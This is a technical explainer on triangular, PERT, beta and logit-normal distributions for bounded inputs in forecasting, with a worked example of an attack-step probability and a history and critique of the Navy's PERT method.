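# Triangular, PERT, beta and logit-normal distributions for bounded inputs

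## What is a bounded input, and why does its distribution matter?

A forecasting model calculates a result from several uncertain quantities, called inputs. Many inputs are bounded, meaning that their values must lie between two limits. A probability or a share of a whole, for example, must lie between 0 and 1. Since the modeller does not know the input's value, they describe it with a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the values it might have. Modellers mostly use four families of distributions for bounded inputs: triangular, PERT, beta and logit-normal. The choice matters because distributions from two of these families can have the same limits and the same most likely value and still lead to noticeably different results.

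One typical bounded input in AI forecasting is the probability of a step in a risk-decomposition chain, which estimates the probability of a harm by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to cyberattacks, where an attacker must first gain access to the target's systems and then deploy malicious code. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the product is exactly the probability of the whole sequence. The paper then multiplies that probability by how often someone attempts the attack and by the damage a successful attack would do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same convention for step probabilities.

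A probability can itself be uncertain, and a distribution over its possible values is called a second-order distribution. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates this with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1/6 and only the throw is uncertain. If someone may have loaded the die, the probability of each face is also uncertain and should be given as a range of values. The chance that a criminal group with a given AI model could write a certain piece of malware is much more like the second case.

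The other case is the automation fraction, f, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. He called his parameter values "basically educated guesses". In his model, people work only on the tasks that AI systems cannot yet do and never have to wait for the automated ones, so the speed-up from automation is 1/(1 − f). His range gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. The speed-up is very sensitive to f near its upper limit of 1, where raising f from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the speed-up from 50 to 100.

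### Densities, quantiles and simulation

Suppose, more crudely than Kwa did, that f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5. The *density* of a distribution is the height of its curve at each value, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them. Here the curve is flat. The total area must be 1 and the interval is 0.25 wide, so the density is 4 throughout, and the probability that f lies between 0.25 and 0.30 is 4 × 0.05, or 20%. (A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.)

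A *quantile*, or percentile, is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The 50th percentile of this flat distribution, its median, is 0.375, and its 95th percentile is 0.4875. Budget-makers often use quantiles. In *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, part of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cost guide, a manager who wants 70% confidence of staying within budget sets aside $1,096,000, the 70th percentile of the cost distribution. The median is $908,000.

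The *support* of a distribution is the set of values to which it gives any probability, here every value from 0.25 to 0.5. The model can never produce a value outside the support, even if that value occurs in reality.

Once several inputs have distributions, few models can be worked out by hand, so modellers use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result and records it. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the recorded results is the forecast. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* estimates the cost of a fleet of 32 drones from seven components, each with a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost. For the software, these are about $32 million, $36 million and $53 million per drone. Adding up the most likely costs gives $2.47 billion for the fleet, but the simulation gives a median of $2.61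 billion and only about a 15% chance of spending $2.47 billion or less.

The gap arises because most of the ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it. The software could cost $3 million less than its most likely figure or $17 million more. A calculation that uses only the most likely values leaves out this skew, and bounded inputs close to one of their limits are usually skewed in this way.

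### Logical limits and judged limits

Some limits are logical, meaning that they follow from what the quantity is and no evidence could change them. A probability cannot exceed 1, and machines cannot do more than all of the tasks. Some quantities have only one such limit. A cost, for example, cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. *Screening of pregnant women for foetal neonatal alloimmune thrombocytopenia*, an economic evaluation, assigns distributions to its inputs on this basis. It uses beta distributions for probabilities and quality-of-life scores, which must stay between 0 and 1, and gamma distributions, which start at zero and have no upper limit, for costs and the yearly number of pregnancies. Murray and colleagues also chose the beta distribution for probabilities partly because it excludes impossible values.

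Other limits are somebody's judgment, such as "no more than 30%" or Kwa's 0.25 and 0.5. A judged limit carries information that a logical one does not, since everybody already knows that a probability lies between 0 and 100%, but it can also be wrong. The two kinds are easy to confuse. *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its risk assessors, tells them to ask for the "physical or plausible range" of each variable, although a physical range and a plausible one are different.

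Cost estimators do not much trust limits set by expert judgment. According to GAO, expert opinion has turned out to cover only 60 to 85% of the possible outcomes, so estimators sometimes widen the range. Slides from the International Cost Estimating and Analysis Association (ICEAA, 2013) describe a joint US government handbook that, as a fixed rule, treats an expert's low and high figures as the 15th and 85th percentiles, which puts the true value outside the stated range 30% of the time. GAO notes that the range can also be too wide, when an interviewee has already padded the pessimistic figure to allow for general uncertainty.

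Consulting and software practice reflects the same doubt. The consultancy EpiX Analytics warns that the end points of a triangular distribution are absolute limits, which people find very hard to estimate, and recommends asking for practical bounds and the chance of exceeding them. GoldSim's *Triangular Distribution* explains that users of the simulation program can enter the outer figures either as the true minimum and maximum, the default, or as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

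GAO's *Common Probability Distributions* lists the triangular distribution's absolute end points as a drawback, but adds that they do not limit anyone in practice because analysts use the distribution in a simulation. This reasoning is hard to follow, because a simulation draws only from the distribution's support. If a triangular distribution ends at 30%, even a million draws will not include a value of 31%.

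### Why a normal distribution fails near a limit

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the most familiar distribution. A modeller sets its mean and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and about 68% of the probability falls within one standard deviation of the mean. Its support is the whole number line, so it can produce values beyond any limit. This matters little for a quantity whose mean is far from its limits. If zero lies three standard deviations below the mean, only about one draw in 700 is negative.

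Suppose a probability is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5%. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean. About 32% of draws fall more than one standard deviation from the mean, half of them on the low side, so about 16% of all draws are negative. When a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps, this error can go unnoticed because two negative draws have a positive product.

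The modeller can discard every negative draw and draw again, but the surviving draws average 6.4%, not 5%. Alternatively, the modeller can set negative draws to zero. The average is then 5.4%, and in 16% of the runs the step, and therefore the whole chain, is impossible. Nobody who estimated 5% meant that. The handbook in ICEAA's slides tells analysts to truncate at zero, a correction that is tiny for costs well above zero but changes the estimate for small probabilities.

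The automation fraction has the same problem at its upper limit of 1. With a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of draws exceed 1. A draw of 1.02 gives a speed-up of −50, and a draw of 0.999 gives 1,000, so a few draws just above or below 1 can dominate the average.

A distribution for a bounded input should respect both limits. EPA's guidance gives the example of an absorption coefficient, the fraction of a substance that passes into the body. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normally distributed, never goes below zero. But it has no upper limit, so it allows values above 1, which are impossible for this coefficient.

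### Odds and log-odds

Another option is to express the probability on a different scale. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). The *log-odds*, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 (0.0101) | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 (0.111) | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 (1) | 0 |
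| 90% | 9 to 1 (9) | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 (99) | 4.60 |

The log-odds scale is symmetrical about 50% and stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%. Going from 1% to 10% covers 9 percentage points and going from 10% to 50% covers 40, but the first move is slightly larger in log-odds, at 2.40 compared with 2.20. This fits the way people think about rare events. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles a risk and moves the log-odds by 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% moves them by 0.04.

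Log-odds also fall without limit as p approaches 0 and rise without limit as p approaches 1. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any log-odds x back to a probability strictly between 0 and 1; for example, −10 gives 0.0045%. A modeller can therefore put a normal distribution on the log-odds and never draw an impossible probability, which is how the logit-normal distribution works. The formula traces the logistic curve, which Kwa uses to turn the growing capability of AI systems into an automation fraction, reasoning that it is the simplest way to map the whole number line onto the interval from 0 to 1.

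### One step, judged between 1% and 30%

One example can illustrate all four families. An expert estimates how likely an intruder who is already inside a company's network is to succeed at the next step of an attack. The expert's most likely value is 5%, the lowest is 1%, and the highest is 30%. These three numbers form a three-point estimate. The estimate is lopsided, because the lowest value is 4 percentage points below the most likely value and the highest is 25 above it. The lowest and highest values are limits the expert has judged, and they lie inside the logical limits of 0% and 100%.

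The expert's "lowest" of 1% and "highest" of 30% could be absolute limits or the 5th and 95th percentiles. If they are absolute limits, the support runs from 1% to 30%. If they are percentiles, the true value has a one-in-twenty chance of being below 1% and the same chance of being above 30%, and the expert hasn't said how far above 30% it might go. The modeller's choice of distribution family determines that, even if the modeller hasn't thought about it.

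Interviewers can remove much of the ambiguity by asking one more question. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and then their confidence that the real value lies between those two limits. If an expert answers 90%, treating the limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles requires a further, mild assumption that the expert would split the remaining 10% evenly between the two sides.

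According to EPA's guidance, the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on the shapes of their distributions, which would make the reading of "highest" matter more than the choice of distribution family. But EPA also cautions in the same passage that the shapes of the inputs can have a large influence on the shape of the output. In the example, the choice of family affects even the average. With 1% and 30% as absolute limits, a triangular distribution has a mean of 12% and a PERT distribution a mean of 8.5%.

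Most of the difficulty is at the high end. Paté-Cornell insists that a risk analysis must represent the extremes even when their probabilities look small, because people have dismissed rare failures as too unlikely to consider and then had to justify themselves after the disaster. Yet analysts usually have the least information about the extremes, a point also made in EPA's guidance. If a safety official asks how likely this step is to exceed 30%, a modeller who took the expert's limits as absolute will say it cannot, while a modeller who took the limits from the same interview as percentiles will say there is one chance in twenty.

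## How do the triangular and PERT distributions work, and where did they come from?

The triangular and PERT distributions both start from a three-point estimate: a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Each distribution's curve runs from a to b and peaks at m, so an expert can supply the numbers without knowing any statistics. The PERT distribution is named after a scheduling method that the US Navy devised in the 1950s for Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Its best-known formula, (a + 4m + b)/6 for the mean, began as a shortcut for that schedule.

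### The Polaris schedule

The Navy office in charge of Polaris had to coordinate 250 prime contractors and more than 9,000 subcontractors (Ellwein, 1966, *A Study and Analysis of the Stochastic Model and Assumptions*). Much of the work was new research, so managers had few records of how long similar tasks had taken. According to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958), a team from the Navy, the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the manufacturer Lockheed started work on the problem on 27 January 1958. PERT first stood for the project's title, Program Evaluation Research Task, and later for Program Evaluation and Review Technique.

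The team drew the programme as a network in which each arrow was a task and each circle an event, such as the end of a test. They expected a full network to have more than 5,000 events. For each task they asked an engineer for an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic time, and used these to calculate an expected time and a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Expected times add up along a path through the network, and so do variances if the tasks are independent. The sum of many independent times roughly follows a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each one, so the team could use a table of the normal curve to find the chance of meeting a date.

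Mosaic Projects' *Understanding PERT* gives an example of four tasks done one after another, with most likely times of 14, 11, 15 and 7 days, which add up to 47. The expected times add up to 48.7 days, because three of the four tasks have more room to run late than to finish early. The standard deviation of the total is 2.4 days, which gives about an 84% chance of finishing within 51 days.

Malcolm, Roseboom, Clark and Fazar (1959) presented the method to operations researchers in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, and it spread fast. Ellwein reports that by 1966 the Department of Defense required its major contractors to use PERT, and the Navy was crediting it with making Polaris ready for combat nearly two years early. According to Mosaic Projects, however, the Polaris programme itself made little use of PERT, and its head, Admiral Raborn, used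 it mainly to manage outsiders. If so, the success of Polaris is poor evidence that the formulas work.

### How the Navy turned three numbers into a curve

Readers of the 1959 paper kept asking where its statements about how long a single task takes came from. Clark (1962) answered them in a two-page letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*, remarking that a non-mathematician had written the paper's analytic details. The derivation was already in an appendix to the Navy's 1958 report.

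It starts with the spread. The team recalled that the standard deviation of a distribution with a single peak is roughly one-sixth of its range, so they set it to (b − a)/6. (In a normal distribution, nearly all the probability lies within three standard deviations on either side of the mean, a total width of six.)

The team did not want to use the likely time, m, as the mean, because they thought tasks would overrun it more often than they beat it. To work out how far the mean should lie from m, they chose the beta distribution. Its density is proportional to a power of (t − a) multiplied by a power of (b − t), where t is the time the task takes. The distribution ends at a and b, and it can be skewed in either direction.

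The peak must be at m and the standard deviation must be one-sixth of the range, and these two conditions determine the two powers. Finding the powers means solving a cubic equation, which was tedious for thousands of tasks. The team therefore solved it for five positions of m and saw that the resulting means lay almost on a straight line, given by (a + 4m + b)/6. The table gives their results, with positions expressed as fractions of the distance from a to b.

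| Position of m | Mean of the beta curve | Mean from (a + 4m + b)/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| 1/8 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| 3/8 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The line fits well except when m is at the very end of the interval, where it underestimates the mean by about 4% of the range.

None of this rested on measured task times. The Navy Special Projects Office wrote that the choice of the beta was "dictated by intuition because empirical evidence is lacking". In many of the engineers' estimates that the team had, the likely time was closer to the optimistic time than to the pessimistic one. That supported the team's suspicion about overruns, but it is evidence only about how engineers estimate.

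The team was also unsure what the pessimistic time meant. They suggested a time that one in a hundred similar tasks might need, excluding "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes. The failure of a research project also counted as an act of God if every expert had expected it to succeed. Yet the beta curve ends at the pessimistic time, b, which implies that no task can take longer. PERT was therefore unclear from the beginning about whether b was an absolute limit or a percentile.

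This did little harm in 1958, because the team used the beta curve only to estimate a mean and a variance, then switched to the normal distribution. A modern simulation draws its values from the curve itself, so the curve's shape and endpoints directly affect the answer.

### Early criticism

MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, examined three sources of error in the figures for a single task: the beta shape, the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and the engineers' imprecise estimates. According to Sullivan and Hayya's summary in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (1978), the errors could reach 33% for the mean and 17% for the standard deviation in extreme cases, but MacCrimmon and Ryavec expected errors of less than 5 or 10% in realistic cases.

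Two beta curves show where the extreme figures, expressed as shares of the range, come from. A curve that peaks at a but is almost flat has a mean close to the middle of the interval. The PERT formula puts the mean one-sixth of the way along, so the error is about a third of the range. A curve with almost all of its probability right next to m has a standard deviation near zero. The PERT rule gives one-sixth of the range, so the error is about 17% of the range. Both curves fit the same a, m and b as the one the Navy had in mind, so an expert who has given only those three numbers has not ruled out either of them.

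Another error came from counting only the longest path through the network of tasks. Suppose two tasks run side by side, each with an expected time of 12 months and a standard deviation of one month, and the next task needs both. The later of the two finishes after about 12.5 months on average, but PERT would have given 12. The Navy team guessed, very roughly, that the forecast for the whole programme might be a couple of months too early. Malcolm and colleagues admitted the bias in 1959, in a passage that Mosaic Projects quotes, and accepted it because they wanted a method that was fast and cheap to run.

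Monte Carlo simulation, which R. M. Van Slyke proposed for these networks in 1963, removes the network error because every run recalculates the longest path. The computing cost was a serious obstacle then, but it fell quickly. Sullivan and Hayya cite an estimate that a dollar paid for about 100,000 computer instructions in 1955 and 100 million in 1970. But a simulation must draw from a complete distribution, so an analyst with three numbers for each task still had to choose a curve. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT* repeats earlier critics' complaint that there was no prior reason for the curve to be a beta.

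### The triangular distribution

The simplest choice is the triangular distribution, whose density rises in a straight line from a to m and falls in a straight line from m to b. The area of the triangle must be 1 and its base is b − a, so its height at m is 2/(b − a).

| Where x lies | Density at x | Probability of a value below x |
|---|---|---|
| Between a and m | 2(x − a)/((b − a)(m − a)) | (x − a)²/((b − a)(m − a)) |
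| Between m and b | 2(b − x)/((b − a)(b − m)) | 1 − (b − x)²/((b − a)(b − m)) |

The mean is (a + m + b)/3, and the variance is (a² + m² + b² − am − ab − mb)/18.

If we treat the expert's 1% and 30% as absolute limits for now, the triangular distribution for the attack step with a most likely value of 5% has a mean of (1 + 5 + 30)/3, or 12%, and a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. The share of the probability below the most likely value is (m − a)/(b − a), here 4/29 or about 14%, so about 86% lies above 5%.

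To draw a random value, the computer picks a number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and finds the x that has probability U below it. If U is less than (m − a)/(b − a), then x = a + √(U(b − a)(m − a)). Otherwise x = b − √((1 − U)(b − a)(b − m)). In the example, (m − a)/(b − a) is 0.138. A U of 0.10 gives a probability of 4.4% for the attack step, 0.50 gives the median, 11.0%, and 0.70 gives 15.3%.

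Analysts were using the triangular distribution long before statisticians wrote much to justify it. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, described it as already popular in Monte Carlo risk analysis and expected easy-to-use financial planning software to spread it further, although it was among the least accurate methods in their tests. Johnson made the statistical case in 1997, proposing it as a substitute for the beta distribution in PERT and similar problems. *A novel extension of the triangular distribution and its parameter estimation* (van Dorp and Kotz, 2002) explains that the beta's two parameters have no clear meaning to an expert and are hard to estimate from data, whereas the triangular distribution's parameters are the optimistic, most likely and pessimistic values.

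Johnson also pointed out that no triangular distribution comes close to a flat curve, or to one that is highest at both ends. People use the triangular distribution because it is convenient, but according to *On the use of the beta distribution in probabilistic resource assessments* (2011), from the US Geological Survey, hardly any real process follows one.

The triangular distribution loses some of its convenience if the expert meant 1% and 30% as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The analyst must then find the ends of the triangle by solving two simultaneous equations, which Keefer and Bodily give. With a peak at 5%, the triangle runs from −3.1% to 38.3%. About 3% of the draws would be negative probabilities, the same fault that rules out a normal distribution near zero. This happens because the left side of the triangle is a straight line, which has to start below zero to leave 5% of the area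 below 1%.

### The PERT distribution in today's software

The modern PERT distribution is also a beta curve stretched over the interval from a to b. With its ends fixed, a beta curve has two parameters left to set. The Navy chose them to place the peak at m and make the standard deviation one-sixth of the range, then approximated the mean as (a + 4m + b)/6. The modern version also places the peak at m but makes the mean exactly (a + 4m + b)/6, and these two choices determine the standard deviation.

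The parameters are

α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a).

The PERT distribution's shape parameters, α and β, always add up to 6. The density at x is proportional to (x − a)^(α−1) (b − x)^(β−1). The variance is (μ − a)(b − μ)/7, where μ is the mean. In the example, α is 1.55, β is 4.45, and the mean is (1 + 20 + 30)/6, or 8.5%.

The PERT distribution's cumulative probability has no simple formula, so values can't be drawn with a square-root formula as they can for the triangular. Software either inverts the cumulative curve numerically or draws a value y between 0 and 1 from the beta distribution with the same α and β and rescales it to a + (b − a)y. The extra computation would have been a burden in 1963, but an analyst today will not notice it.

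Many descriptions of PERT still give its standard deviation as (b − a)/6, which is wrong for the distribution that the software draws from. When m is exactly in the middle, the variance is (b − a)²/28, so the standard deviation is the range divided by 5.29, about 13% more than the one-sixth rule gives. When m is at one end, the standard deviation is the range divided by 7.1, less than the rule gives. The rule is correct when m is about 15% of the range from one end. The example is very close to that point, with a standard deviation of 4.80 percentage points against 4.83 from the rule. Van Dorp and Kotz note that the triangular distribution's standard deviation is always more than one-sixth of the range. It is the range divided by a number between 4.2 and 4.9.

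The two distributions disagree about nearly everything except where the curve peaks and where it ends:

| One step, with a = 1%, m = 5%, b = 30% | Triangular | PERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| Median | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Probability of a value below 5% | 14% | 28% |

The reason for the different means is easiest to see from the midpoint of the interval, 15.5%. The PERT mean lies one-third of the way from the most likely value to the midpoint, so it is 3.5 points above 5%. The triangular mean lies two-thirds of the way, 7 points above 5%. If m were at the midpoint, the two means would be the same. The more lopsided the estimate, the further apart they are. (How much probability each curve leaves near 30% is a separate matter.)

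The gap between the two averages compounds over a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, the expert gives the same three numbers for each, and the errors in the four estimates are independent. The average of the product is then the product of the averages. With triangular distributions it is 0.12⁴, or 0.021% (about one in 4,800). With PERT distributions it is 0.085⁴, or 0.0052% (about one in 19,000). The choice of distribution alone changes the estimated risk by a factor of about four. Multiplying the four most likely values instead would give one in 160,000.

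Neither average follows from the expert's answers. A curve with a single peak at 5% could be almost flat from 5% to 30% and nearly zero below 5%, which would put the mean close to 17.5%. It could also be almost flat from 1% to 5% and nearly zero above 5%, with a mean close to 3%. Any mean between those two is possible. A modeller who picks a triangular or PERT distribution is therefore adding a judgment about the average, usually without asking the expert whether it seems right.

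Both methods are still in everyday use. In *Approaches for estimating activity durations and probabilities*, Smith (2026) lists the plain average of the three points and PERT's weighted mean among the techniques that project planners have widely used. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* attributes the popularity of the two distributions to their needing only three points, which people believe are easy to obtain. It also finds that the distributions introduce significant errors.

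### The weight of 4

Much of the difference between the two means comes from how heavily each weights the most likely value. Van Dorp and Kotz suggest thinking of the mean as the average of a small imaginary sample. The triangular sample has one observation at each of a, m and b, while the PERT sample has one at a, four at m and one at b. They propose asking the expert directly how important the most likely value is compared with either limit, and using the answer as the weight.

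In *modified PERT*, which several simulation programs offer, the user sets this weight. Call it λ. It replaces the 4 in the formulas for α and β, the mean becomes (a + λm + b)/(λ + 2), and the variance becomes (μ − a)(b − μ)/(λ + 3). For the attack step, the choice has these effects:

| Weight λ | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Average chance of completing four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5% | 8.4 | 1 in 1,700 |
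| 1 | 12.0% | 7.0 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 6.0 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 4.8 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 6 | 7.6% | 4.1 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 18 | 6.1% | 2.4 | 1 in 75,000 |

A weight of 0 makes the curve flat, so the most likely value has no influence. A weight of 1 gives the same mean as the triangle but a somewhat larger spread. Users who think ordinary PERT is too narrow typically choose a weight between 2 and 3.5.

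The weight determines the mean, but it determines the spread only if the modeller has also chosen a beta curve. Van Dorp and Kotz's two-sided power family, for example, replaces the straight sides of the triangle with curves. With a weight of 4, it has the same mean as PERT for the attack step, 8.5%, but its standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points instead of 4.8.

The Navy team treated the weight of 4 as only a reasonable guess. They described it as moving the expected time one-third of the way from the most likely time to the midpoint of the range, and they wondered whether a quarter, a half or a tenth would be better, which correspond to weights of 6, 2 and 18. They decided to make the fraction adjustable in their computer program so they could test how much the schedule depended on it. They also planned to reconsider it once enough Polaris tasks were finished to compare with the engineers'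 estimates. The standard PERT distribution still uses 4.

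## How well do three-point estimates match what they are meant to describe?

Many different curves can have the same minimum, most likely value and maximum. In *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* (*Decision Analysis*, 2023), Imran Khan, Eric Bickel and Robert Hammond compared the two distributions with others that share these three values and found significant errors. They also found that distributions specified by their median usually fit better than those specified by their mode (the most likely value).

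### Errors when the expert is exactly right

Keefer and Bodily measured such errors in 1983. They took 78 beta distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, some nearly symmetrical and some very lopsided, and assumed that an expert reports the required points of each one perfectly. They estimated the mean and variance from those points alone and compared the results with the true values.

| What the expert reports | Method | Average error in the mean | Average error in the variance |
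|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and mode | Triangular | 95.5% | 1,040% |
| Limits and mode | PERT formulas | 41.7% | 549% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles and mode | Triangular, fitted to the percentiles | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Weighted average | 0.02% | 0.46% |

The weighted average in the last row, which Keefer and Bodily call the extended Pearson-Tukey approximation, replaces the curve with three values. The median gets a probability of 0.63, and the two outer percentiles get 0.185 each.

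The triangular distribution appears twice in the table, with very different errors, so the main problem is using the absolute limits to fix its position, not its straight sides. The worst case in the test set is a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 60, which peaks at 1.7% and has a mean of 3.2%. Its support extends to 100%, but the chance of a value above 20% is only about 1 in 50,000. With a maximum of 100%, the PERT formula gives a mean of 17.8% and the triangular formula gives 33.9%.

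Few experts with that belief would give 100% as the maximum. If one said 15%, PERT would give a mean of 3.6%, which is nearly right, even though 15% isn't the maximum. Keefer and Bodily's averages therefore probably overstate the errors modellers make in practice. The example also shows that PERT can be more accurate when the expert gives a value below the maximum that the method calls for.

### Why the median does better than the mode

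The attack step, with limits of 1% and 30%, shows why the median is more informative than the mode. Suppose the modeller knows that the distribution is a beta between those limits but not how concentrated it is. If the expert gives a mode of 5%, raising the weight on the mode from 2 to 18 moves the mean from 10.3% to 6.1%. If the expert instead gives a median of 8%, the same change in concentration moves the mean only from 9.1% to 8.2%. The mode moves from 2.7% to 7.4% in that case, but its position has little effect on the mean.

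The mode also depends on the scale. A beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 18 peaks at 5.6% when plotted against probability. The same distribution peaks at the point corresponding to 10% when plotted against log-odds, because the log-odds scale spreads out the values near zero. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore give "most likely" values that differ by almost a factor of two if one used probability and the other log-odds. Their medians would both be 8.7%. Keefer and Bodily credit Pearson and Tukey with the general observation that any increasing change of scale converts each percentile to the same percentile on the new scale.

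An interviewer can check a median by asking whether the expert would as happily bet on a value above it as below it, but no equally simple bet tests a mode. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters*, a later paper on the same kind of approximation, also argues that people can judge the points used in that approximation more reliably than those used in PERT.

Interviewers in other fields mostly ask for quantiles. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, report that most published protocols record an expert's judgment as a set of quantiles, typically the median and the upper and lower quartiles. The modeller then fits a distribution, but a family with two adjustable parameters generally cannot match three quantiles exactly. The paper surveys distributions that match them by construction. In one example, experts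 had judged what proportion of citrus fruit a moth had infested. A bounded distribution built from three of their quantiles reproduces all three exactly, while the beta distribution that the original assessors fitted only comes close. With this method, the bounds on a proportion can be its logical limits, 0 and 1, so nobody has to guess a maximum.

Keefer and Bodily warn against relying on three percentiles when a distribution is very skewed or sharply peaked, and they showed the effect by testing their weighted average on lognormal distributions. A lognormal distribution with its 5th and 95th percentiles at 1% and 30% is skewed enough for this to matter. The weighted average underestimates its mean by about 2%, which is harmless, but its variance by about 40%.

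### Can anyone state an absolute maximum?

GAO found that experts' ranges miss many outcomes. But an expert who says "highest" may have meant a percentile, so the finding does not show how badly people judge absolute limits.

A stated maximum is also hard to test. If an expert gives 90% ranges for a hundred quantities, about ten of the true values should fall outside them. Only three misses would show that the ranges were too wide, and thirty would show that they were too narrow. If the expert gives absolute limits instead, no true value should fall outside them. A single miss proves that a limit was wrong, but the absence of misses is weak evidence that the limits are good, because anyone can avoid misses by making every range enormous. A careful expert estimating a probability might reasonably refuse to name any maximum below 100%.

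RISK-ACADEMY's *Flexible distribution is better than Triangular or PERT*, a risk consultant's blog post, points out that the minimum and maximum are the 0th and 100th percentiles, and argues that people are overconfident about extremes. It recommends asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, or even the 20th and 80th. This is a practitioner's opinion, but Keefer and Bodily made a similar assumption. They shortened an older five-point method partly to avoid asking for the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which they considered difficult to judge, and the 0th and 100th are unlikely to be easier.

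Yet the formulas depend heavily on these answers. If the expert on the attack step had said 45% instead of 30%, the triangular mean would have risen from 12% to 17% and the PERT mean from 8.5% to 11%.

### What recorded project times look like

Project managers can compare their estimates with records of how long tasks took. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) report an analysis of such records from several kinds of project. They divide each task's actual time by its estimated time, then measure the spread of these ratios with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The lowest value was about 0.37, the median about 1 and the highest above 2.

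That is more spread than either three-point distribution can produce. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the coefficient of variation never exceeds 0.71 for a triangular distribution or 0.85 for a PERT distribution. Trietsch and Baker considered the PERT calculation a good approximation only up to 0.66, and 80% of their cases exceeded that limit. A lognormal distribution was statistically plausible in every case, although sometimes only after they corrected for staff who finished early but reported finishing on time.

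However, a better curve did not make the forecasts reliable. Trietsch and Baker took nine projects run by the same manager and added up the task times in each, as if the tasks had been done one after another. They then calculated the date that each project should have had a 90% chance of meeting by PERT's reasoning. They replaced the beta curve with a lognormal one and used a realistic spread, both of which could only help PERT, but eight of the nine projects still missed their dates.

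They attribute the failure mainly to consistently optimistic estimates, and the rest to the assumption that the tasks' errors were independent. No task in any of the nine projects was recorded as finishing early. In a second group of five projects, where optimism mattered less, three totals fell in the top or bottom 1% of the distribution PERT predicted.

Assuming that task times are independent makes a long project look too predictable if the tasks share a source of delay. For 100 independent tasks with the same expected duration and a coefficient of variation of 1, the coefficient for the total is only 0.1, because overruns and early finishes largely cancel. If a common factor, such as an understaffed team, also multiplies every task time, its effect does not cancel. When that factor has a coefficient of 0.3, the total's coefficient cannot fall below 0.3, however many tasks there are.

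Trietsch and Baker propose calibration as a remedy, which means using the record of old estimates to correct new ones. A planner collects the ratios of actual to estimated time from earlier projects, then uses them to simulate the new project, with a separate common factor for each project. When they tested this on the nine projects, using the other eight as the history for each, eight of the nine finished by the date that the simulation gave a 90% chance of meeting. PERT's inventors recognised the need for calibration in 1959, and a study in 1971 found historical ratios useful, but according to Trietsch and Baker, PERT "remains uncalibrated to this day".

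Nine projects under one manager are a small sample, and Trietsch and Baker were promoting a replacement for PERT. But their test separates errors in the shape of the curve from optimism in the estimates, two faults that critics often treat as one. Changing the curve's shape doesn't correct the estimates of an engineer who expects every task to go well.

### The two-sided power distribution

To repair the shape, van Dorp and Kotz add a fourth number, n, to the triangular distribution's a, m and b. The density is

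- (n/(b − a)) × ((x − a)/(m − a))^(n−1) for x between a and m
- (n/(b − a)) × ((b − x)/(b − m))^(n−1) for x between m and b.

When n = 2, the curve is the triangular distribution, with straight sides. When n = 1, it is flat. When n is above 2, the sides curve inwards, so the density falls steeply from a tall peak and then levels off. When n is between 1 and 2, the sides bulge outwards, and when n is below 1, the curve is highest at the two ends.

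The mean is (a + (n − 1)m + b)/(n + 1), so n − 1 is the weight on the most likely value and n = 5 gives the PERT mean. For the attack step:

| n | Mean | Median | Standard deviation (points) | Probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 8.4 | 14% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 6.4 | 14% |
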